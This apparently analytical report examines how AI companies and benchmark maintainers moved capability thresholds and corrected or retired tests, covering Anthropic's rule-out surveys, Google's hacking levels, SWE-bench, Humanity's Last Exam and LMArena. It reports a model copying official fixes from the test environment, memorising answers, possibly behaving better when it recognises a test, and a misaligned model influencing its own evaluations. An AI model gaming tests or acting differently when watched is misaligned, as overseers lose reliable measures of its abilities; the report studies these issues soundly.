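| Speeding up the training of a small model | 4 times | 16.5 times | 34 times | 52 times |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 90% | 69% | 66% | 77% |

Anthropic deliberately set a low cutoff of 0.6 for the research exercises. It was confident that a model scoring below that could not replace an entry-level researcher, and a higher score called for closer scrutiny. The company was right that 0.604 did not prove the model had crossed the capability threshold, because a model can do well on short exercises and still struggle with a vague three-week project.

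Anthropic's other argument, that Opus 4.5 had "just barely" reached the rule-out lines, was weaker. That is true of the research exercises but not of the training task, where the model achieved four times the required speed-up. Even a narrow pass meant that the test no longer ruled anything out.

### What the staff answered

To examine Opus 4.5 more closely, Anthropic had 18 employees, mostly recruited from the 30 heaviest users of its coding agent, each spend more than two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic decided it would rule out that the model had crossed the threshold if fewer than half thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of its boost to productivity was below threefold. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with serious caveats.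 The median estimate was a doubling of productivity.

Anthropic deserves credit for stating a cutoff, but it chose a strange one. Eight of the 18 experienced users could have said the model could do a junior colleague's job, and the company would still have ruled this out. If eight of them believe that, the model isn't clearly below the threshold.

Three months later, the survey became the main evidence in assessing Opus 4.6. The model had passed so many of the automated tests that Anthropic considered them useless for ruling out that it had reached the threshold, and expected to stop using them. With an experimental set of tools, Opus 4.6 made the low-level code run 427 times faster, which Anthropic estimated would take an expert more than 40 hours. Under time pressure, Anthropic had also used the model itself to debug the tests and analyse their results. It acknowledged that a misaligned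 model could influence the tests meant to measure it, but considered the risk insignificant here, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Opus 4.6.

This time Anthropic asked 16 employees from a wider range of jobs and set no threshold in advance. It asked them whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that better tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model was already one.

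Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It said each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so it reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job. One of the five was the employee whose missing answer Anthropic had counted as a "no".

Anthropic had good reason to contact some of the respondents, because several had given answers that didn't fit together. For instance, they said the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that suggested the model had reached the threshold. If two of the other eleven respondents had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have corrected them. METR noted that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation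 than on a form. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong here, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR's objection to the answer options is more serious. The lowest probability that an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 percent. Even if all 16 had chosen "unlikely" without any follow-up, their answers would not have ruled out a substantial risk that the model was over the threshold. The form also opened with a statement that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for a chance below 1 percent.

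Asking staff is still sensible, because they do the job in question and no fixed set of tasks captures what a researcher does in a month. Anthropic's employees gave specific reasons for doubting Opus 4.6, such as that it handled new information poorly and had difficulty keeping track of large amounts of code. The company also found real research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level employee would have found straightforward. It admitted that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was correct but that the process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for the next major model. That seems right, because the survey's weaknesses matter little until a model is close to being able to do the job.

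### Acting as if the model had crossed

Anthropic found a better way to handle its own uncertainty. It already had the ASL-3 security that the entry-level research threshold required. With Opus 4.5, it committed to meeting the threshold's other requirement by promising a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. It could then comply with its policy without deciding borderline cases.

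This is what a company should do when it can no longer prove that a model is safe. The reports also gave outsiders something to check. Anthropic had published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, it again accepted the conclusion, "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR was also more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, but no company can have that evidence before a release.

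Anthropic did not write a full report on Opus 4.5. The model was above the 0.6 threshold, but the company had promised reports only for models clearly better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic relied on a preliminary audit and on its strong belief that it could make at least as good a case as it had for Opus 4. That belief may be correct, but the company had not written the case down for anyone to examine.

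The reports also don't cover the danger that progress outpaces the company's ability to assess risk, which even a model with no hidden goals could cause. The company met the threshold's requirement by publishing a sabotage report, but it still didn't know how much the model was speeding up research.

### A warning line that moved

Anthropic also used staged rule-out tests for biological weapons, and it changed a numerical threshold in them. In one trial, biologists with PhDs wrote a protocol for recreating a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures, each of which would make the whole procedure fail. Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two results that it would treat as an important signal: an average score more than twice that of people with only the internet, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

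The group with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the internet group and averaged 5.8 critical failures, which Anthropic later gave as 5.6. Both results fell just short of the company's thresholds for concern, which were a doubled score and an average as low as 4.5 failures. In the next system card, for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 1.8 and no longer listed the doubled score as a threshold. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. It did affect the result two months later for Mythos Preview, whose users averaged 4.3 failures, according to that model's system card. That average would have met the old threshold but not the new one.

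Anthropic argued that the lower figure better reflects the obstacles people meet when they try to turn a written protocol into a real virus. A protocol with four fatal mistakes doesn't work, so a threshold of 4.5 can't mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous. But Anthropic had registered that threshold as a signal of growing capabilities, and a useful warning has to come before the danger. With the threshold at 1.8, the warning comes only when the average protocol has fewer than two fatal mistakes.

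When Anthropic registered the first line, it said it might revise it because it considered the line very cautious. It also announced the new line with a model that would have passed under either. Both facts make the change look less self-serving, but Anthropic did know how close Opus 4.5 had come. The difference between 4.3 and 4.5 is also too small to mean much with 12 people in the group, and the groups had different numbers of days to finish. By April, Anthropic was using the trial to assess help with known weapons, and it was already applying strong filters against such help. Under the old line, Anthropic would probably not have had to do anything new for Mythos Preview, but the result would have counted as a warning.

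Anthropic removed another biology test soon after a model passed it. Opus 4.5 had crossed the lower threshold on three of six computational tasks, and Anthropic cited its failure on the other three in explaining why the model didn't need ASL-4 safeguards. Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold on all six. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic dropped the test because of new concerns about the task descriptions and scoring, and added that the test had played only a very limited role. The flaws may well be real, but Anthropic, like Alder with its stray files, reported them only after a model had passed.

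### When the trend bends as well

By April 2026 Anthropic had stopped using its automated research tests to decide whether a model had reached the research threshold, which by then concerned the doubling of overall progress. It looked instead at how fast models were improving. It reasoned that a steady pace would rule out AI dramatically accelerating research, though a rising pace would not prove it.

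The trend became between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep with Mythos Preview, depending on the calculation, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the evidence. Anthropic concluded that the gains came from sources other than AI-driven research and that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was less confident than before. Within months, the replacement for the saturated tests had also failed to rule out the danger, and Anthropic again relied on its own judgement.

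It was right to ask about causes, because more computers or better human ideas can also make models improve faster. But outsiders can't easily check the answer. They can compare 0.65 with 0.6, but only people inside the company know where a research idea came from and how much a model contributed to it. In a survey consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, one of 18 employees thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. By then, however, the policy no longer had a threshold corresponding to that question.

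Outside testing can make up for some of this. For Mythos 5, in June, Anthropic relied on the trend and on a comparison with its own engineers, whom it judged to be still far more capable than the model. METR also tested the model and reached a consistent result. On new biological weapons, Anthropic called its judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. Here too, the evidence now comes mainly from people. MCNAIR reviewed the weapons assessment of the later Mythos 5.1 and noted that it depended heavily on tests that take a lot of human work.

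According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic treated the saturated tests in its August 2026 risk report as a reason for less confidence but not for a higher rating, even though Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products.

The treatment is logically correct, since passing a test that every new model passes is no evidence of danger. But it is unclear what happens when confidence falls. Anthropic accepted in its February report that it would need to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less sure about Opus 4.6. That helps readers, and Mowshowitz found the August report a moderately positive surprise because it disclosed so much that the company could have withheld. But a longer report doesn't protect anyone the way better security or a delayed release does. Anthropic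 could have named a level of uncertainty at which it would apply the safeguards anyway, as it had in effect done with the sabotage reports.

### Google's new hacking tests

Google DeepMind replaced its hacking tests before its models had saturated them, but it also changed the threshold. Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the first level for hacking if it significantly assisted with high-impact attacks and cut the money or resources needed for them by at least a factor of ten. Under the September 2025 version, a model must help enough with such attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google released Gemini 3 Pro two months later and concluded that the model had not reached this level.

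Watchorn and Frederiksen, board members of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, argue that Gemini 3 Pro may have crossed the February threshold. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from the older set of tests, up from six for earlier Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 from the new set. They conclude that a model could go from one side of the threshold to the other without becoming any safer, because Google had changed both how the threshold was defined and how it was measured.

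The new definition is stricter for some models and looser for others. If a model cuts the cost of an attack from $1 million to $100,000, it meets the February definition. Under the September definition, Google has to estimate how many more attacks will follow and how much damage they will do. If only a handful of groups would attempt the attack, the extra harm may be small. Conversely, a model that halves the cost of a fraud open to thousands of criminals could cause severe harm, even though the saving is far less than tenfold. The September definition is closer to what people fear, but it replaced a number with the word "severe", which gives Google more discretion.

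Google said it introduced the new tests because it expected the old challenges to soon become inadequate for measuring its models. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 on the old challenges proved it right. It is better to have harder challenges ready in time than to look for them after a model has passed, and Google reported the scores on both sets, so readers can see how much the change of tests matters. Watchorn and Frederiksen are therefore too pessimistic when they write that outsiders can't tell real safety improvements from reclassification, since in this case outsiders can at least see that the tests got harder. But Google's explanation covers only the tests, not the move from costs to harm.

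The scores don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro crossed the February threshold. Solving 11 out of 12 hacking challenges doesn't prove that a model makes an attack ten times cheaper, only that the old tests can no longer rule it out. The score of zero out of 13 doesn't rule it out either, because a model that can solve one in ten such challenges would still fail all 13 about a quarter of the time. A model might also save attackers a lot of money by doing the routine parts of their work, even if it can't complete a realistic attack from start to finish. The February threshold could lie anywhere between the two sets of challenges in difficulty.

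The claim that Gemini 3 Pro "may have" crossed the February threshold is fair, but there is no good evidence that it did. Google could have tested this by having security experts carry out realistic attacks in a closed environment, with and without the model, and publishing how much time and money it saved them. A tenfold saving would have meant the model had crossed the threshold, whatever its score on either set.

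## Benchmarks whose questions were corrected or withdrawn

A change to a public benchmark affects every company that reports a score on it, whereas Google's replacement of its hacking challenges affected only its own models. Maintainers can remove faulty questions, repair them or abandon the whole set. They usually do this after someone has investigated why models keep failing, so they already know the scores when they make the change.

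SWE-bench, a test of how well AI models fix real software bugs, is the best-documented case. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators reduced it to 500 tasks in 2024. OpenAI abandoned that version in February 2026, and in July it withdrew its recommendation of the replacement.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

The original benchmark, published in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or change request that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

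The benchmark then runs the project's own tests on the model's code. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others passed before and should still pass if the repair hasn't broken anything else. The model can't see any of these tests, and it solves the task only if its code passes all of them.

Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, so a different repair that works just as well can fail. In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions. A model that fixes the fault but names its function something else fails the task. Tests can also check too little, so a model can pass with an incomplete repair. A fair correction requires looking for both problems, because they shift scores in opposite directions.

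### The screening of 2024

OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for "medium" autonomy in its first Preparedness Framework, and worried that the benchmark understated what models could do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how badly the tests excluded valid fixes. A single rating of 2 or more was enough to remove a task.

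The developers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for unclear issue descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. OpenAI rejected 68.3 percent of the tasks in all and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest, including as many of the hardest ones as it could.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 to 33.2 percent, although the model was the same. Some of that increase may have come from easier tasks, since about 22 percent of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the new set. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones. That fits its explanation that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

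These figures also give a rough idea of how many good tasks the screening removed. If the 500 tasks are typical of the 31.7 percent that survived, they account for about 10.5 of GPT-4o's original 16 points. The other 5.5 points would then have come from the rejected tasks, which means GPT-4o solved about 8 percent of them. Either some of the rejected tasks were possible, or their tests were loose enough to accept incorrect fixes. OpenAI thought the screening was probably too strict.

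The developers did not rate how lax the tests were, though they could mention it in a comment. They screened much more thoroughly for correct repairs that failed than for wrong ones that passed. This favored higher scores, which benefited every company advertising one. However, the correction also tightened OpenAI's safety policy, because a higher score brought a model closer to the autonomy threshold.

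OpenAI published all the developers' ratings. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of the original tasks, so anyone who had kept a model's result for each task could calculate its new score without rerunning the model.

Companies continued to leave out some tasks themselves. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. Leaving tasks out is fine as long as the company gives the number, but it can matter when scores are close. A model that solves 357 of 477 tasks scores 74.8 percent, or 71.4 percent if the 23 missing tasks count as failures.

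### OpenAI gives up on its own benchmark

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising. The best score had gone from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every problem the engineers found.

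The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, and in 18.8 percent they checked for things the issue didn't mention. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, described a single bug, but its tests covered three because the programmers had fixed all three at once.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of the full benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6 percent. A score of 80.9 percent was already close to that limit. The limit assumes that the other 418 tasks are sound, but OpenAI had audited only 56 of them. It did not check the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, which is where incorrect fixes that pass lax tests would appear.

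OpenAI also stopped because models had been trained on the answers. The projects are public, so their code and release notes end up in training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced the setting.

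OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official repair and tried different ways to get each model to reproduce it. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced at least some repairs or task descriptions in detail, and Gemini did so when given only a task's ID number.

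This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that helped them. OpenAI showed a few striking examples and gave no count of the affected tasks. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, which gives some idea of how much of GPT-5.2's score may come from memorization. The problem was foreseeable, since OpenAI had warned when it launched Verified that large models had probably seen tasks taken from public code.

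OpenAI was auditing a test on which it was also competing, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark on which it had announced a record for GPT-5.3-Codex less than three weeks earlier. The switch did not clearly favour OpenAI, however, since the ranking on *SWE-Bench Pro*, a page by the benchmark's maintainer, Scale Labs, gives Claude Opus 4.5 45.9 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex 41.0. OpenAI also used its own models as examples of the problem.

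OpenAI's omissions are harder to defend. It published every rating in 2024, but this time it named only a few of the 82 tasks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticises the company for publishing its finding without the verdict on each task. With the full list, any developer could have recomputed its old scores without the faulty tasks, and outsiders could have checked whether the engineers were right. SWE-bench's creators still listed Verified on their website in June 2026.

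### The replacement lasts five months

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid the weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. Another 276 come from the private code of start-ups, and Scale keeps 858 more in reserve. Experts added a list of requirements to each task so that it would include any names the tests depended on, such as "get_annotation".

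The day after OpenAI recommended Pro, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common problem was tests that checked too little. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address. In another, the tests were wrong, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. One person's audit with an AI assistant is weaker evidence than OpenAI's review by six engineers per task. But a random sample can reveal lax tests as easily as strict ones, whereas OpenAI had picked its 138 tasks because a model failed them.

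SWE-Bench Pro still became popular. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, uses it to track progress on a public dashboard, as described in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months.

OpenAI published its own audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the total. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the total. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description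 specified one space and the hidden test required two.

This audit was fairer than the one in February because it also counted tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it in only 4.1 percent. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict for any of the 286 tasks that the filter flagged. A filter that raises so few false alarms has probably missed some faulty tasks among the other 445, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher than 30 percent.

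The record score also suggests that models were getting credit they hadn't earned. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solves all the sound tasks and only those scores 70 percent. A model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, memorized the answers or benefited from lax tests.

Some models had looked up the answers in the test environment, which contained each project's full history, including the official repair. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, found Claude doing this. Datacurve also checked 30 random Pro tasks and found that the tests rejected correct repairs 24 percent of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5 percent of the time. Datacurve had an obvious interest in making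 Pro look bad, but its findings fit with those of the forum post and OpenAI.

The company Artificial Analysis had used a hard selection of Pro tasks in its ranking of coding agents. It replaced them with DeepSWE in June, a few weeks before OpenAI's retraction, because models were copying the official repairs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, gained most visibly, rising from 65 to 76 points and overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, according to The Decoder. Codex had scored only 31 on the Pro tasks. The ranking averages three tests, so replacing the 31 with a score of about 64 would be enough to explain the 11-point rise.

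OpenAI had something to gain from Pro's decline, but the retraction was justified because others had already found the same faults. One of them had warned about the benchmark the day after OpenAI first recommended it. OpenAI should have audited Pro before recommending it. As in February, it did not publish its verdict on each task, so developers could not recompute their scores. In October, Scale's page for the benchmark still listed all 731 public tasks without mentioning the audit.

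Ganhotra points out that developers keep advertising scores they no longer fully trust. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it added a note to the Pro score about evidence of memorisation. Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies also reported results on internal tests, which outsiders can't check.

OpenAI didn't name a new successor, and Artificial Analysis hasn't settled on one either. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* includes a version history, which shows that FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in October. DeepSWE had seemed a good candidate. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks written from scratch, with graders that check what the software does and not how the programmer wrote it. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, so a company with a competing product is again writing the test.

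In November Artificial Analysis corrected another of its tests, the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, using a method that OpenAI could have copied. The 66 tasks stayed the same, but the new graders no longer rejected certain valid solutions and were harder to cheat. Artificial Analysis applied them to answers saved from earlier runs, so the old and new scores remain comparable.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

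Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields, compiled by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. To keep it hard, the organisers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. This made errors more likely, because if a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question looks hard. Reviewers also didn't have to verify an answer's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

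FutureHouse noticed the errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its AI agent for searching scientific literature on the benchmark. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes its audit at length. Using outside experts and its own tools, FutureHouse concluded that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29 percent (± 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, but people have only ever made five atoms of it, and it may be neither noble nor a gas.

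Not all of FutureHouse's examples are that clear. It objected to the answer that adult snakeflies, a kind of predatory insect, feed on nectar, because it couldn't find good sources for this, though the question's author had cited several papers. FutureHouse may well be right, but failing to find a source doesn't prove the answer wrong. It also had an interest in the outcome, since every faulty question excused a failure of its own agent.

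The maintainers responded in September 2025 with their own review. The revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of expert disagreement at about 18 percent for a selection of biology, chemistry and health questions. If a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the rate rose to 25 percent, just below the range FutureHouse had given. Much of the gap between 18 and 29 percent therefore comes from how many experts have to object. The maintainers compared their rate with that of other difficult benchmarks, which is a weak defence because an exam needs questions with one correct answer, and experts who disagree can't provide it.

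FutureHouse and the exam's maintainers also revised the exam separately. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had checked, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The maintainers started HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version, according to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale AI also describes how the maintainers cut the main set from 2,700 public questions to 2,500, partly by removing those that a model could answer with a web search. Removing those questions made the exam harder for models with search tools, so not all of the maintainers' changes have favoured the models.

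The most thorough repair came from a team at Alibaba that included developers of its Qwen models, which are themselves tested on the benchmark. The team checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), leaving 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions concern only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The team then tested the models on the text questions in the old and new versions.

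| Model | Original score (%) | Score after revision (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 9.1 |

Every model scored higher on the corrected exam, but the ranking barely changed. Alibaba's model gained slightly less than the 9-point average, and DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, gained the most. Nothing in these scores suggests that Alibaba corrected the exam in its own favour.

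On the questions where the team changed the problem or the answer, scores rose from 8–20 percent to 43–52 percent. The team had reviewed every question, whether or not models had got it right, rather than looking only for answers that had unfairly counted against them. Most of the remaining errors were bound to be unfair failures because the organisers had removed the questions that models answered "correctly" at the start.

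The way the team found errors deserves more suspicion. It had several leading models answer each question eight times and compared their answers with the official one. Human experts made the final decisions, but they knew the models' answers. If the models share a popular misconception, a correct official answer could look doubtful. The team published its changes question by question, so other experts can check for this.

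### Two scores for o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly secret. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent of them. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved only about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better internal setup. The problem sets also differed, as OpenAI's result came from a set of 180 problems and Epoch's came from a later set of 290.

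The new problems alone can't explain the drop. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems. If the larger set contained all the old problems and o3 failed every one of the 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5 percent. The rest of the difference must come from the computing power, the setup or the model itself. OpenAI had released a different version of o3 from the one it tested in December.

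Many people suspected something worse, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only when OpenAI announced o3, and later admitted it should have been more open. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The low April score is, if anything, mild evidence that it kept its word, since a model trained on the solutions should have done well in Epoch's test too. OpenAI still benefited from the higher figure for four months, and Epoch deserves credit for publishing a result that embarrassed its funder.

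Keeping FrontierMath's problems secret protects them from the leaks that compromised SWE-bench Verified, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes like those FutureHouse found in Humanity's Last Exam. Outsiders have to rely on Epoch to find and correct wrong answers. OpenAI is one of the few others that can check the answers, and it has the most reason to check the problems its own models failed.

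## Benchmarks whose scoring or entry rules changed

Maintainers can change which model comes first in a benchmark without changing its tasks, by altering how they score answers, which models may enter, or how much help a model gets during the test. The most popular chatbot ranking has no fixed tasks, so changing these rules changes the whole benchmark.

### How votes become a rating

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and ignores votes cast after that, according to Contrary Research. The research group LMSYS launched the site with the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2023 and had collected over 800,000 votes by March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024).

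The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. In this model, a chatbot with rating R_A beats one with rating R_B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). Equal ratings mean each chatbot wins half the time, a 10-point lead means winning 51 percent of the time, and a 100-point lead means 64 percent. The site picks the ratings that best fit all the votes at once, so a chatbot gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

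Small differences in win rates therefore decide the top places. The maintainers have changed their rules on which votes count, how much each vote weighs and which models may take part.

### Meta's two Mavericks

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In a launch post that the software developer Willison reproduced, Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

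The version that people could download was a different model from the one that had ranked second. When LMArena added it to the ranking, it placed below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already months old. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who had to scroll down to 32nd place to find it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index ranks the released Maverick 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time.

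LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matches. The Decoder noticed that the version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena wrote that Meta's "interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It announced that it was updating its rules to prevent such confusion, and from then on ranked only the unmodified Maverick.

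Meta had labelled the version experimental, so it had not entirely hidden the difference. LMArena shares the blame. It later said that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the high place it gave a customised model that differed from the public one. Still, LMArena was right to tighten its policy, because people use the ranking to choose a model and it should rank the model they will get.

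### Taking style out of the vote

LMArena already had a partial remedy for long, heavily formatted answers. In August 2024, LMSYS had introduced "style control", which adjusts chatbots' scores for the length of their answers and the number of headers, bold passages and list items. It compares the two answers in every vote on these features, estimates how much voters reward each feature, and subtracts that effect from the chatbot's score.

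Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one wins 57 percent of the votes only because it writes longer answers. The ordinary method would rate it 50 points higher. If votes on other chatbots show that the extra length is worth 50 points, style control rates the two as equal.

The correction changed several models' rankings. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place with a version of GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. The correction can also penalize answers that are longer because they explain more, which voters are right to prefer. As introduced, it covered only four features, and emoticons weren't among them, so a company could still gain by tuning its model for any appealing habit left out.

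LMSYS at first showed the corrected ranking as an option beside the ordinary one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* implies that it had become the default by August 2025, when the site made an exception for its search ranking and went back to the ordinary method because style affected votes on search answers differently. The maintainers already knew which models the correction would help when they made it standard, but there is little reason to suspect favouritism, because they had announced the method a year earlier and applied it to every company's models.

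### Testing many versions and publishing one

Three weeks after the Maverick episode, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that LMArena's entry rules favoured large companies. The site let developers test unreleased models anonymously and publish only the results they liked. The paper counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before the release of Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's match data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent.

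Testing many variants raises the best score even if none is better than the others. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and each score has a 95 percent margin of error of plus or minus 20 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points too high by chance. A company that tests only one variant gets no such advantage.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of this effect. The paper had suggested that private testing could add 100 points or more, but LMArena pointed out that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. LMArena estimated that a company that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain around 11 points, enough to win 51.6 percent of matches against an equally strong model. The gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in after release.

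LMArena is probably right that fresh votes correct for luck, since a new sample doesn't repeat the accidents of the old one. But its further claim, that any substantial gain must come from a better model, doesn't hold for Meta's experimental Maverick, the case that started the argument. That version scored high because Meta had tuned it to please voters, and Meta released a different model. More votes for the experimental version would only have confirmed its high score.

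The two sides also disagreed about several figures:

- The paper reported that models could improve by up to 112 percent by training on data from the site. LMArena replied that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI, and not the votes of real visitors.
- The paper put the share of open-source models at 8.8 percent, whereas LMArena counted 40.9 percent of models as open. LMArena's figure includes models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download.
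- The paper treated different scores for identical copies of a model as a sign of unreliability. LMArena answered that the scores, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping margins of error.

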